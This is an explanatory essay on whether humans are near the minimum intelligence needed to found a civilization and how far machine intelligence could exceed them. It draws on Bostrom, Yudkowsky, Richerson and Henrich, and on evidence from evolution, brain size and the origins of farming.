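# Are humans the stupidest species that could build a civilization? The argument for large headroom above human intelligence

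## What Bostrom and Yudkowsky said about the human level

As far as anyone knows, only humans have started a technological civilization, meaning a society whose technology keeps accumulating, from farming and cities through to industry and science. Since the late 2000s, a number of writers on artificial intelligence have argued that humans have about the least intelligence with which a species could do this, and that far more capable minds are possible. On this view, being the only species to start a civilization doesn't mean humans are near the upper limit of intelligence. If these writers are right, there is no special reason to expect machine intelligence to stop at the human level.

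The best-known version of the argument is one sentence in *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom's book about machines that outthink people in almost every field and the dangers of building them. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote that humans are "probably better thought of as the stupidest possible biological species" able to start a technological civilization. He reasoned that humans hold this niche because they got there first, which is no evidence that they are the species best adapted to it.

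### The remark and its place in the book

The sentence is more cautious than it sounds. Bostrom's "probably" and "better thought of as" indicate that he was suggesting a way to think about humans rather than reporting a measurement. He was also talking about possible species, including ones that never existed, and suggesting that one noticeably duller than humans would never have started a civilization. The claim would be trivial if it covered only actual species, since humans are the only one that has done so. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage's (2015) review of the book, leaves out both the hedge and the merely possible species. Its summary of Bostrom's view is that humans are "simply the dumbest animals capable of building a global community".

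Pablo Stafforini's online collection of quotations used to credit the sentence to page 53 of Bostrom's book. A newer copy credits Bostrom's *Science AMA series* (2014), a question-and-answer session on Reddit, but keeps the page number. Reddit threads have no pages, so the new credit looks like a mistake. In the reading guide to the book that Katja Grace ran in 2014, *SRG 4* puts biological cognition and the rest of chapter 2 on pages 36 to 51, and *Superintelligence 5* starts chapter 3, on the forms superintelligence could take, at page 52. Page 53 would therefore fall in chapter 3, but the sentence fits the subject of chapter 2 much better. Most likely it belongs in that chapter's discussion of biological enhancement, and page 53 comes from a printing with different pagination.

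In chapter 2 Bostrom considers several ways something much smarter than present-day humans might come about, including artificial intelligence, copying a human brain into software, and improving human brains directly. He thinks better nutrition would bring modest gains, but genetic selection might eventually produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. That would be possible only if human brains are not already about as good as brains can get. Bostrom therefore denies that *Homo sapiens* has reached the "apex of cognitive effectiveness attainable in a biological system", and he makes the same point more vividly in the remark about the stupidest possible species. In this context the remark is about biology, and it supports the idea that evolution left room for better brains. Bostrom had separate reasons for thinking that machines could go further still.

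Bostrom returned to the human level in chapter 4, which covers how fast an intelligence explosion might happen. (In an intelligence explosion, AI improves AI, and each round makes the next easier.) Brundage notes that in that chapter he followed the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in suggesting that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. Bostrom wrote that a dumb person and a clever one have "nearly indistinguishable minds" when one stops looking at them from a human point of view. If so, an AI that improves at a steady pace might spend very little time between the level of the dullest person and that of the cleverest.

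### Yudkowsky in 2008

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in a long series of blog posts whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, a process they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

Hanson doubted that one small project could race ahead of everyone else. His example was Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team produced the mouse and a working hypertext system, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s without having overtaken anyone. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the better precedent was the arrival of human brains, which did overtake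 every other species. He attributed the difference largely to how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own capacity to produce more. The human level therefore came into the debate as a historical precedent, and the two men disagreed about what the change from apes to humans foretold.

Yudkowsky had set out his picture of that level some months earlier, in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). In lectures, he wrote, he would first draw the scale of intelligence as it looks in everyday life, a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. Then he would draw the scale he thought people needed for talking about AI, on which the mouse, the chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left and the line continues to the right. He put the two humans close together because, he argued, both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic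 differences between them are minor "engine tweaks". He added that both are much further from a chimpanzee than from each other, and that a chimp could not tell them apart.

At a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter looked at Yudkowsky's drawing and told him that Einstein should be way off on the right. Yudkowsky put this down to a cultural gap between people who grew up on science fiction and people who didn't. But there is a good point in what Hofstadter said, or at least close to it. Yudkowsky's scale measures distance in brain design, and one could just as well measure what a mind can accomplish. By that measure, a small change in design might make an enormous difference. One person works out general relativity, while another with the same brain parts cannot follow the explanation. The two measures could also disagree elsewhere on the line, since a mind could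 be very far from Einstein's in design and only somewhat better at physics.

Yudkowsky put planet-sized computers and godlike minds from novels on the right of the scale, but admitted that this was generalizing from fictional evidence. He had better evidence that human brains are badly suited to science. They evolved for chasing deer and then, he guessed, for arguing over who deserves more of the meat. A person needs full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. If an important insight takes five minutes, a month of sixteen-hour days has room for 5,760 of them, far more than any human scientist has. That calculation isn't entirely serious, since nobody knows whether insights could come back to back. But the general point is close to Bostrom's later one about adaptation. If a brain that evolved for other tasks can do physics, a brain that does it better is probably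 possible. The argument doesn't establish how much worse a brain could be and still found a civilization.

During the debate, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky tried to explain why human ancestors acquired a whole series of mental improvements that chimpanzees did not. He granted that nobody could speak with authority on this, but guessed that one improvement led to another. In his account, modelling other minds improved self-modelling, which supported recursion, which made language possible. Language led to politics, which rewarded outwitting people. He called this a cascade, and said that humans "fell up the stairs". Natural selection did not have to speed up, because each improvement put the next within reach. He explained later history in the same way. Farming led to trade and debt records, and so to writing. It also led to surpluses and cities, and eventually to people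 who could spend their whole lives thinking about one subject.

The same post tells the story of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under a Chicago sports field in 1942. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of further fissions caused by the neutrons from one fission. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away, and at 1 or above it sustains itself. Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the reactor's 56th and 57th layers. When the team let it run, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes, but at 0.9994 the reaction would have died away.

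Yudkowsky told the story for what it might suggest about self-improving AI, and left even that analogy to the reader. He didn't connect it to the threshold idea, though it is easy to read it that way, with humans as the species at 1.0006 and chimpanzees just short of 1. Neither *My Childhood Role Model* nor *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* says that humans are close to the minimum for civilization. If anything, a cascade could be a reason to doubt it, because a species that gains several steps of intelligence at once might end up well above the lowest level from which a civilization can start. Yudkowsky returned to the human level in a 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

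### Earlier versions of the idea

Other people in the same circle stated the threshold idea more plainly. Anna Salamon, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, wrote that humans are "only just on the cusp" of general intelligence. She mentioned this in passing as a reason for something else, and a reader spelled out the evolutionary reasoning in a comment. At some point a species appeared whose cleverest members were clever enough to transform the world. That was very recent by evolutionary standards, so natural selection has had hardly any time to add to their intelligence since. Humans should therefore be about as stupid as a species can be while still having some members able to transform the world.

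Bostrom's figures show economic growth accelerating far beyond the pace of biological evolution. He writes that in early prehistory, human productive capacity took around a million years to grow enough to sustain another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC the same growth took two centuries, and today it takes ninety minutes.

Unlike Bostrom's sentence, the comment also refers to a species' smartest members. Most people in any society invent nothing of importance, and perhaps civilization depends on the few who do. If so, the average intelligence can be lower than one might think, and population size matters because a larger population has more exceptional people. This would also explain how Yudkowsky's two humans can achieve very different things despite being similar in design. If the ability needed to invent things falls in the middle of the human range, a small difference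 in ability can put one person above that threshold and another below it.

Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher who usually signs as Gwern, instead imagined that a less intelligent species had come first. It would have met the same problems humans met, with less ability to solve them. This argument has the advantage of needing no assumption about the pace of evolution, but it shows only that a less intelligent species would have had a harder time. That species might have failed, or it might have taken an extra hundred thousand years to develop farming and still built a civilization. A 2012 blog post argued in response to Gwern that something other than intelligence was holding civilization back.

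### Two claims on one line

Here, "intelligence" means the general ability to learn, reason, plan and invent across many kinds of problem. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, credited this ability with humanity's dominant position on Earth and called brain power "arguably" the main limit on how fast civilization develops. Measuring intelligence on a single scale is a simplification, because a mind can be better by being faster or by solving problems that others cannot solve at any speed, and a large group can outdo each of its members. A single scale is still enough to make a few distinctions.

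The *threshold* is the minimum intelligence a species needs to start a technological civilization. The *ceiling* is the highest intelligence possible for a given kind of mind, and *headroom* is the distance from human intelligence to the ceiling. The *threshold claim* is that humans are only slightly above the threshold. The *headroom claim* is that the ceiling is far above humans. Bostrom and Yudkowsky believe both, but either could be true without the other. The sketch below shows the threshold (T), humans (H) and the ceiling (C) at invented positions.

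```
Both claims true
|-----------------T-H---------------------------------------C

Threshold claim true, headroom claim false
|-----------------T-H-C

Headroom claim true, threshold claim false
|-------T-----------H---------------------------------------C
```

In the middle case, humans were barely smart enough to start a civilization and are also nearly as smart as anything can be. The threshold claim allows for this coincidence. Perhaps brains become much harder to improve shortly above the level that civilization requires. In the bottom case, humans were already far above the threshold when their civilization began, so a much less intelligent species could have started one. This distance above the threshold is called *overshoot*. Bostrom's reason, that humans got there first, is evidence against a large overshoot only if intelligence was the last thing missing, because a species can be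 intelligent enough for a very long time and still lack something else it needs.

Biological brains also have limits that computers don't, such as skull size, the width of the birth canal and food supply. According to The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, the ultimate limits of information processing in machines "far exceed those of a biological cortex however far enhanced". That could be true even if humans were already the best that biology can do, so the middle case might apply to brains and the top one to machines.

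Popular accounts tend to conflate these claims. How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!*, a magazine article on the dangers of AI, quotes Bostrom's sentence to support the idea that Einstein is no fundamental limit, then immediately describes a machine marching past "Mount Einstein". The first half of the sentence, where Bostrom denies that humans are the smartest possible biological species, bears on the limit for brains. The more famous second half is about the threshold for starting a civilization, and a machine could pass Einstein whether or not that half is true.

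## The case that humans are near the minimum and far below the maximum

Technically Exists' short blog post *How intelligent are we?* contains most of the argument. It starts from three spans of time. The brains of rat-like animals took about 50 million years to evolve into something like a chimpanzee's. Chimpanzee-like brains then took only about 5 million years to become human brains, with minor changes in structure. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago. From these time spans, the blogger reasons much as the reader who commented on Salamon's remark did, and reaches the same conclusion.

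Together with the remarks by Bostrom and Salamon, this gives an argument in five steps:

1. Intelligence rose slowly in the human line, over millions of years.
2. Once human ancestors were intelligent enough to start a civilization, they started one soon afterwards by evolution's standards.
3. So they had little time to become more intelligent than they needed to be, and the first builders of civilization had little overshoot.
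4. Whatever fixed the threshold did not also fix the ceiling.
5. So the ceiling is probably not close to the threshold, or to humans.

The dates in the blog post don't establish step 2. Farming began only 12,000 years ago, so people today have much the same brains as the first farmers. But overshoot depends on how long human ancestors were capable of civilization before they began one, and nobody knows when they became capable. Technically Exists assumes that this delay was short, but people who think climate or culture determined when farming began deny that.

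The threshold depends on how much intelligence farming, trade and toolmaking require, and the ceiling depends on physics and on how good a brain or a program can be. If the two are unrelated, it would be an odd coincidence for them to fall at nearly the same level, which is the reasoning behind step 4. The exception is the middle case of the earlier sketch, in which brains become much harder to improve just above the threshold. Anyone who relies on step 4 needs some evidence that this didn't happen.

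### How much overshoot a delay allows

Brain size gives a rough way to quantify step 3. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) estimates that the brains of hominids (here, humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) quadrupled in size over five million years. If brains grew by a constant percentage each year, over a delay of *t* years they grew by a factor of 4 to the power *t*/5,000,000.

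| Delay between reaching the threshold and starting a civilization | Growth in brain size during the delay |
|---|---|
| 12,000 years (as long as farming has existed) | 0.3% |
| 115,000 years (roughly the time since the last ice age began) | 3% |
| 300,000 years (about the age of the oldest *Homo sapiens* fossils) | 9% |

These differences are small. Yudkowsky notes that a brain 25% larger is still within the range of living people, and at this rate a species' brain would take about 800,000 years to grow that much. Step 2 therefore only needs to be roughly true, because civilization could have begun hundreds of thousands of years after humans became capable of it, and its founders would still have exceeded the minimum by less than many people today differ from each other.

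But brain size is only a proxy for intelligence. Among living people it correlates with IQ at only about 0.3, and childhood nutrition may explain part of that. Yudkowsky himself thinks most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans lies in how the brain processes information rather than in how much tissue it has. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, he reasons, so if a scaled-up ape brain had been enough, the evolution from ape to human would have taken much less time. A few improvements in processing during the delay, to language for instance, could have raised intelligence a great deal without making the brain any larger.

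Growth wasn't steady either. Yudkowsky describes the fossil record of brain size as linear or moderately accelerating, and acceleration would make the later rate higher than the average. But Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so growth may have stopped by the end. Doubling the rate raises the 300,000-year figure to about 18%, and stopping growth brings it to zero. The calculation shows how little evolution usually does in 100,000 years, but it can't rule out a late burst of improvement.

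### Evolution as a slow designer

Yudkowsky's 2013 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded, is mainly about how much an AI could gain by using its intelligence to improve itself. Part of his answer is that there is "great visible headroom" above the human level, which he argues mostly from how human brains evolved and how well they work.

Natural selection improves a species slowly. If a new gene gives its bearers a fractional advantage *s* in reproduction, it has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the population size. For a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the spread takes 875 generations. At 25 years per generation, that is about 22,000 years, longer than farming has existed. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine car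 engines improving this way since the Model T, with each 2% gain taking a thousand generations and having a 4% chance of adoption.

Many genes can spread at once, so evolution as a whole is faster than this example suggests. But a gene that helps only in the presence of another gene can't spread widely until the other is common, which limits how fast complicated machinery can evolve, however strong the selection. Yudkowsky also mentions a claim that human genetic change sped up as much as a hundredfold after farming began. Much of that change may have involved traits such as the ability to digest milk and wheat. If some of it raised intelligence, people today are further above the threshold than the first farmers were.

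Evolution also can't plan ahead. Freely rotating wheels are very efficient, but evolution has produced them only a few times because useful intermediate forms are rare. An engineer can picture the whole wheel before making it. Yudkowsky infers that engineers can reach designs that evolution almost never finds, and that this probably holds for minds too.

The case for headroom depends on two facts: evolution is slow, and it started working on human intelligence recently. Slowness alone wouldn't be enough, because selection can find very good designs given enough time. ATP synthase, an ancient molecule that cells use to store energy, contains one of biology's rare wheels and may have come under more pressure to be efficient than almost anything else in biology. Human intelligence has had only a few hundred thousand generations to evolve since the split from chimpanzees.

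### No sign of diminishing returns

If evolution had been close to the maximum possible intelligence, one would expect improvements to have become harder to find, but Yudkowsky sees no sign that they did. By his figures, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took 1.8 million. If the second step had been ten times as hard, it would have taken about 32 million years.

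He raises the objection that nobody knows whether the two steps were equally large. He replies that brain size, throat shape, tools and campfires all look like steady or slightly accelerating progress. He adds that if each advance had been harder than the last, hominids should have slowed down and other species should have nearly caught up. Many species are poisonous, for example, and none is far ahead of the rest, but humans have no close competitor in intelligence.

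A more serious objection is that selection for intelligence probably became stronger as hominids came to compete more through intelligence. Stronger selection could have kept progress steady even as returns diminished. Yudkowsky accepts that selection probably intensified, but he argues from the formula for how genes spread that if new mutations had come to bring only tiny advantages, most would have died out and progress would have stalled. He allows an exception if people competed to mate with whoever seemed cleverest, because a slight edge in intelligence could then have brought a much larger reproductive advantage. That seems a real gap in the argument, since nobody knows how much of human evolution worked this way. Still, the record shows no clear slowdown on the way up to humans. A ceiling just above them would require improvement to become much harder immediately afterwards, and Yudkowsky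 knows of no reason why it would.

### What growing brains imply

Yudkowsky bases an argument on the growth of hominid brains. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to the immune system or other organs. A trait is in evolutionary equilibrium when selection no longer changes it, because the drawbacks of increasing it further match the benefits. At that point, an extra unit of energy used by the brain helps reproduction about as much as it would elsewhere in the body.

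Now suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy. If the animal is already clever enough for its purposes, its brain should shrink and its body should save the energy. Similarly, people whose rooms are already bright enough keep the same brightness and spend less when they buy more efficient bulbs. But hominid brains grew fourfold even as they became more efficient. Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more valuable. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, in which cheaper light leads people to buy so much more of it that their total spending rises.

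For selection to favor larger brains, a larger brain had to produce noticeably better thinking, and better thinking had to produce more surviving children. Yudkowsky says this inference shows the direction of the effect but very little about its size. It also assumes that energy did not become easier to obtain. If meat and cooking supplied more calories, brains could have grown partly for that reason, although extra calories wouldn't explain why the brain grew so much more than other organs.

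It also matters why the growth stopped. The birth canal may have limited it. A baby with a head three times the normal size could not be born, so such a brain could never have evolved, even if it would have been superintelligent. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the dangers of AI, uses this explanation. The birth canal can widen only so far before it interferes with walking, whereas connecting ten times as many chips can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power.

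In 2013 Yudkowsky was less sure that the birth canal was the limit, because some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survive, and Neanderthals had large heads too. He concluded that selection had not strongly favoured larger brains in very recent evolutionary history. Either extra brain tissue had stopped adding much intelligence, or extra intelligence had stopped leading to many more children. Only the first would be evidence against headroom, and we can't tell from skulls which it was. His favourite example of the top of the human range is the mathematician John von Neumann, who had one child and a brain not visibly much larger than average. One man proves little, but he illustrates that greater intelligence need not lead to more children, and that large gains in ability need not require a much larger brain.

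### Brains adapted to other tasks

The rest of Yudkowsky's case builds on his 2008 point that people do science with brains that evolved for other work. Chess gives a rough idea of how inefficient this makes them. Garry Kasparov could compete with the computer Deep Blue while examining about two moves a second, so he was clearly using a lot of his brain. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, played far better than Kasparov and ran on 2.8 billion operations a second. Yudkowsky's crude estimate for a brain is 10^16 operations a second, over three million times as many as Deep Rybka 3 used.

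Counting a brain's operations is guesswork, and a specialised program has none of a person's other abilities. The comparison still suggests that a brain can be very inefficient at a task even when its owner is among the best in the world at it. Yudkowsky admits that no single study shows the human mind to be badly designed. He says the impression comes from long familiarity with research on reasoning errors.

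Neurons are also slow. They fire about a hundred times a second, so a person can perform at most about a hundred sequential steps in that time, even if billions of neurons work in parallel at each step. Yudkowsky imagines people talking nonstop for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds. That conversation would contain about 10^12 remarks, and an ordinary processor from 2013 performs a hundred times as many steps in a day.

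This is evidence of headroom for machines rather than for biological brains, which are unlikely to escape the limits of neurons. Yudkowsky gives it little weight because he expects better algorithms to matter more than speed. He points out that humans dominate the Earth without having the fastest neurons of any species.

### Headroom without the threshold claim

None of this evidence depends on how little intelligence a civilization requires. If archaeologists discovered that *Homo erectus* had built towns a million years ago, that would seriously weaken the threshold claim, because a much less intelligent species would have done what supposedly required human intelligence. But neurons would be just as slow, and people would still be using brains that evolved for other tasks.

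Yudkowsky comes closest to the threshold claim when he discusses whether humans owe their success to gains that can happen only once, such as language. He is willing to believe that human ancestors crossed some important threshold, but doubts that "such a young species as ours" is already 99% of the way over it, rather than 10% or 0.03%. MIRI similarly argues that humans are a young species and that evolution has only begun to explore possible minds. Like step 2, both arguments rely on how recently humans appeared, but neither depends on knowing the minimum intelligence for civilization.

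Other writers argue for headroom without mentioning the threshold. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, says that human abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit". A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Signals in a brain travel at a few hundred metres a second at most, about a million times slower than light in an optical cable. Carlsmith also cites the variation in ability among people and between species, and the tasks at which machines already match or beat humans. The variation is the weakest of these reasons, because it shows only that changes to a brain can make a large difference, which would be true even if the cleverest people were already at the ceiling.

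*Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, puts the burden of proof on those who think human brains are near the limits of possible intelligence. AI Impacts knows of no reason to think they are. It does list some tasks on which people are close to the limit, such as tic-tac-toe, which humans can play perfectly, and choosing lunch from a menu. A machine might do these things faster or more cheaply, but not much better. Headroom therefore differs from task to task, and AI Impacts had seen no careful accounting of where it lies. For the physical advantages of computers, it quotes Carlsmith's summary of Bostrom, so the three sources share a single argument on this point.

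Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, discuss the possibility of a practical ceiling in the first chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), according to *Humanity's Special Power*, part of the book's online supplement. Another part, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, compares human brains with those of chimpanzees. Human brains are three or four times larger but otherwise look much the same. They changed gradually, yet a huge gap in ability opened up. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence of at least one threshold effect, in which a little more of the same thing has a much larger result. This effect, like the cascade Yudkowsky described in 2008, differs from the threshold claim. They don't know what the crucial change was, and they say their argument about the danger of AI does not need thresholds.

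Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the most recent of these cases in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts large groups of AIs working together. Their reasons have less to do with the brain's flaws than with the advantages of software. An AI can be copied along with everything it has learned, and the copies can share new lessons directly. They also report an argument that human limits may have helped. Because people can take in and pass on so little information, they have to form deep abstractions, and a machine without that bottleneck might never learn to. If this is right, removing a biological limit won't always make a better mind.

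### What large headroom leaves open

A high upper limit on intelligence doesn't determine how fast AI would approach it. Yudkowsky describes, but does not expect, what he calls an "intelligence fizzle", in which the return on thinking grows only with the logarithm of the effort. An AI that puts a million units of work into improving itself gets back 6 (taking logarithms to base 10). If it reinvests those 6 units, its return rises only to about 6.000003, so it almost stops improving, however far it is from the limit.

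Outside money and hardware could keep AI progress going. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, AI would advance one step a year if each step in ability took ten times as much effective compute as the last. If ability instead grew in proportion to effective compute, it would grow tenfold a year. They consider both patterns possible, along with anything in between.

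MIRI expects AI to pass through the human range quickly, and cites the board game Go, where programs went from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one to the best players within about a year. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay *The Problem*, a critic objected that Go was unusual, and that AI had not overtaken people so quickly in chess, mathematics or writing code. The critic agreed that many people wrongly think superintelligence is impossible, but argued that a few years with AIs of roughly human ability would leave the world much better prepared for what came next. A defender of the essay conceded that its wording on this point was "decidedly hyperbolic".

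Greater intelligence might also bring less power than one would expect. Genewein and colleagues point out that experiments on living things and whole societies often have to run in real time, and that building things takes time and energy. They don't think known limits settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them. A single human without education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. People became powerful in groups, with technology and knowledge that others had passed on. Carlsmith adds that AI systems could also form groups and use technology, so they might become powerful in the same way.

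## The objection that climate and culture, not intelligence, set the date of civilization

The threshold claim assumes that human ancestors started a civilization soon after they became intelligent enough to do so. *How minimal is our intelligence?*, a 2012 LessWrong post replying to Gwern, disputes this and points to climate and food to explain the timing.

The post begins with Ur, in what is now southern Iraq, which was a trading village 6,000 years ago and the heart of a city-state a thousand years later. A city needs food that it can grow every year and store through a famine. Wheat and barley, unlike bananas, keep for years. People were building crude stone silos by 9500 BC, and by 6000 BC they had storehouses that could preserve 80 tons of wheat for at least four years. Following the geographer Jared Diamond, the post adds that the Fertile Crescent, an arc of Near Eastern farmland,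 had an unusual variety of wild grains because three landmasses meet there. Farming took off once the climate settled after the last glacial period, a long cold spell that ended about 12,000 years ago.

An earlier warm period began about 130,000 years ago, but nobody farmed then. The writer's explanation is that growing brains need a fatty acid that was hard to get. Until about 80,000 years ago, when a new gene let people make it from other foods, they supposedly depended on fish from African lakes and rivers and so could not reach the Fertile Crescent. The writer concludes there is "no cause to suppose" that people 100,000 years ago would have developed civilization much sooner, even with all of today's genes for intelligence.

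The gene is the weakest part of this argument, and the post's account of climate has much better support. *Homo sapiens* fossils from the Skhul and Qafzeh caves in Israel are roughly 100,000 years old, so people had reached the edge of the Fertile Crescent before they supposedly could. The conclusion is also about genes, whereas Gwern's suggestion was about how intelligent people actually were. Hunger and disease can lower intelligence, so if better food after the glacial period raised it, that gain could still have started civilization.

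### Farming in a glacial climate

Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) ask *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* and argue that it was. The Pleistocene was the epoch of the ice ages, and the Holocene is the warm epoch that began 11,600 years ago. The last glacial period was dry, and the air held about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with 250 at the start of the Holocene, so plants grew less. The climate was also less stable. Water temperatures off California varied by about 8°C, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene. Richerson and colleagues suggest that floods and droughts of a kind that now come once a century might have come once a decade. Stored grain can carry a village through one bad winter but not through several bad years in a row. Richerson and colleagues can't tell which of these conditions did the most harm.

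The end of the glacial period was close to a natural experiment. The climate warmed about 14,500 years ago, and the Natufians of the eastern Mediterranean settled in villages and lived partly on wild wheat and barley. Then a cold, unstable climate returned for over a thousand years, and they went back to mobile hunting and gathering. When the climate warmed again, their successors domesticated the same plants. Carbon dioxide kept rising throughout the cold spell, which suggests that the unstable climate hindered farming independently of low carbon dioxide.

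An older theory holds that people took up farming when their numbers had slowly grown too large for hunting and gathering. Richerson and colleagues test it with the standard equation for a population *N* approaching the most its land can feed, *K*:

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*)

A population that starts at 1% of its carrying capacity (*K*) and can grow by at most 1% a year (*r* = 0.01) reaches 99% of *K* in about 920 years. People with fully modern behaviour had lived through some 30,000 years of glacial climate, so if crowding were enough to drive people to farm, they would have started far earlier. The calculation doesn't depend on high densities. Richerson and colleagues consider one hunter-gatherer per square kilometre very optimistic, whereas the figure in the LessWrong post is one per acre, about 250 times as many.

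Those 30,000 years are also evidence against the idea that people simply needed time to learn about plants. People in the Near East went from ordinary hunting and gathering to farming villages in about 4,000 years.

Later research has mostly supported a role for climate but has not settled how large it was. Cosmos' *Agriculture arose from surplus, not hunger* reports a modelling study in which improving conditions favoured denser populations in every known centre of farming around the time domestication began there. *Pathways to social inequality* (2021) calls the contribution of the stable Holocene climate "still widely debated". "Impossible" may also be too strong. *Let's go fishing*, a 2021 study of how small societies feed themselves, cites new evidence suggesting that people were already cultivating wild cereals late in the Pleistocene.

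### The same invention on several continents

People invented farming many times. *Let's go fishing* counts at least eleven regions that domesticated plants or animals independently. The earliest domestic cereals are 12,000 to 11,000 years old. Richerson and colleagues point out that each region began with local species and had no farming neighbours at the time. People in eastern North America were growing sunflowers, squash and goosefoot about 6,000 years ago, long before maize reached them from Mexico.

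If farming had to wait for a gain in intelligence, it is hard to explain why isolated populations began farming within the same 7,000 years. Suppose ten such populations each became intelligent enough at a random moment in the past 100,000 years. The chance that all ten moments would fall within the same 7,000 years is less than one in a billion. A change in climate would explain the timing better, because it reaches every continent at once.

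If all these populations inherited enough intelligence from common ancestors, as a defender of the threshold claim could say, those ancestors must have had it before their descendants separated. People reached New Guinea and Australia around 50,000 years ago, and New Guineans probably invented farming independently, although Richerson and colleagues found the evidence hard to interpret. If they did, and the ability was inherited, people had been capable of farming for about 40,000 years before anyone did it.

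The dates also differ by thousands of years from one region to another, and the peoples of California and Australia never farmed before Europeans arrived. Differences in intelligence explain this poorly, because people everywhere had much the same brains. Local plants and circumstances evidently mattered a great deal.

### The warm period nobody used

In an online exchange in 2025, a defender of the threshold claim accepted that the end of the last glacial period triggered farming, but replied that the glacial period had delayed it only briefly by evolutionary standards. Most of the evolution from ape to human took place over spans of 100,000 to 10 million years, and the last glacial period lasted only about 100,000 years. By the earlier calculation from brain growth, a delay of that length leaves little room for intelligence to overshoot the threshold. The defender then asked why, if human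 intelligence had stopped rising long ago, nobody started a civilization in the warm period before the glacial period. The critic suggested that either people then were just short of the ability to farm and slow evolution closed the gap, or natural selection on humans changed during the glacial period.

Richerson and colleagues, the leading proponents of the climate explanation, lean towards the defender on this point. They think the people of that time were very likely "neither cognitively nor culturally capable" of developing farming. Some had modern anatomy, but they behaved like earlier humans, and archaeologists have found none of the tools that intensive use of plants requires.

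They also consider whether the earlier warm period was less suitable. Antarctic ice shows a short peak of warmth, unlike the long plateau of the Holocene. But carbon dioxide stayed high for about 20,000 years, and some northern records show a stable climate from about 127,000 to 117,000 years ago. *Uncooling the planet*, a 2025 paper on rewilding, goes further, describing the Holocene as mostly "just another interglacial", whose stability stands out mainly because humans flourished in it. If so, people had about 10,000 years of suitable climate without building a civilization, more than twice as long as the Near East later needed.

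The absence of farming in the earlier warm period is evidence against a purely climatic explanation. It doesn't show that intelligence was the problem, because Richerson and colleagues suggest that people may have lacked the necessary brains or culture. By the end of the last glacial period, people had been using the basic technology for exploiting plants for at least 10,000 years, whereas people in the earlier warm period started with much less. They were also probably few, and one warm period without farming is a small sample.

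### Culture and the idea of a threshold

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that cumulative culture was central to human evolution. Cumulative culture is the knowledge and skills that people pass on and improve over generations, beyond what one person could invent. Once there was something worth learning from others, genes that made people better learners spread, including genes for larger brains. Better learners built up more knowledge, which made learning even more valuable. In Henrich's account, genes and culture had been driving each other this way for hundreds of thousands of years, and perhaps much longer, before anyone farmed.

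Henrich argues that without this inheritance, individual humans are not much more intelligent than other apes. In one set of experiments, two-year-old children and chimpanzees did about equally well at problems involving space, quantity and cause, but the children were far better at learning from a demonstration. He also describes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived comfortably. The explorers had the same brains as the locals and strong reasons to solve the problem, but they didn't know how to find and prepare the food.

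A model Henrich published in 2004 shows why numbers matter. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. The most likely result falls short by an amount *a*, but results vary by an amount *b*, and now and then someone does better than the original. With *N* learners, the average skill changes each generation by

−*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill therefore accumulates only if *N* is greater than e^(*a*/*b* − 0.577). If *a*/*b* is 7, the group needs about 620 people. If *a*/*b* is 8, because the skill is harder to copy or the learners are worse at copying, the group needs about 1,670. A smaller group gradually loses the skill.

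Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia about 10,000 years ago. The few thousand people there ended up with much simpler tools than the mainlanders, which he attributes to their small numbers rather than to any loss of intelligence. Other researchers dispute that explanation, but the model doesn't depend on this example. If, as the model implies, a less intelligent species can make up for poor copying with a larger or better connected population, then there is no single threshold of intelligence for civilization. "The stupidest possible species" would then mean the stupidest for a given population size and stock of knowledge.

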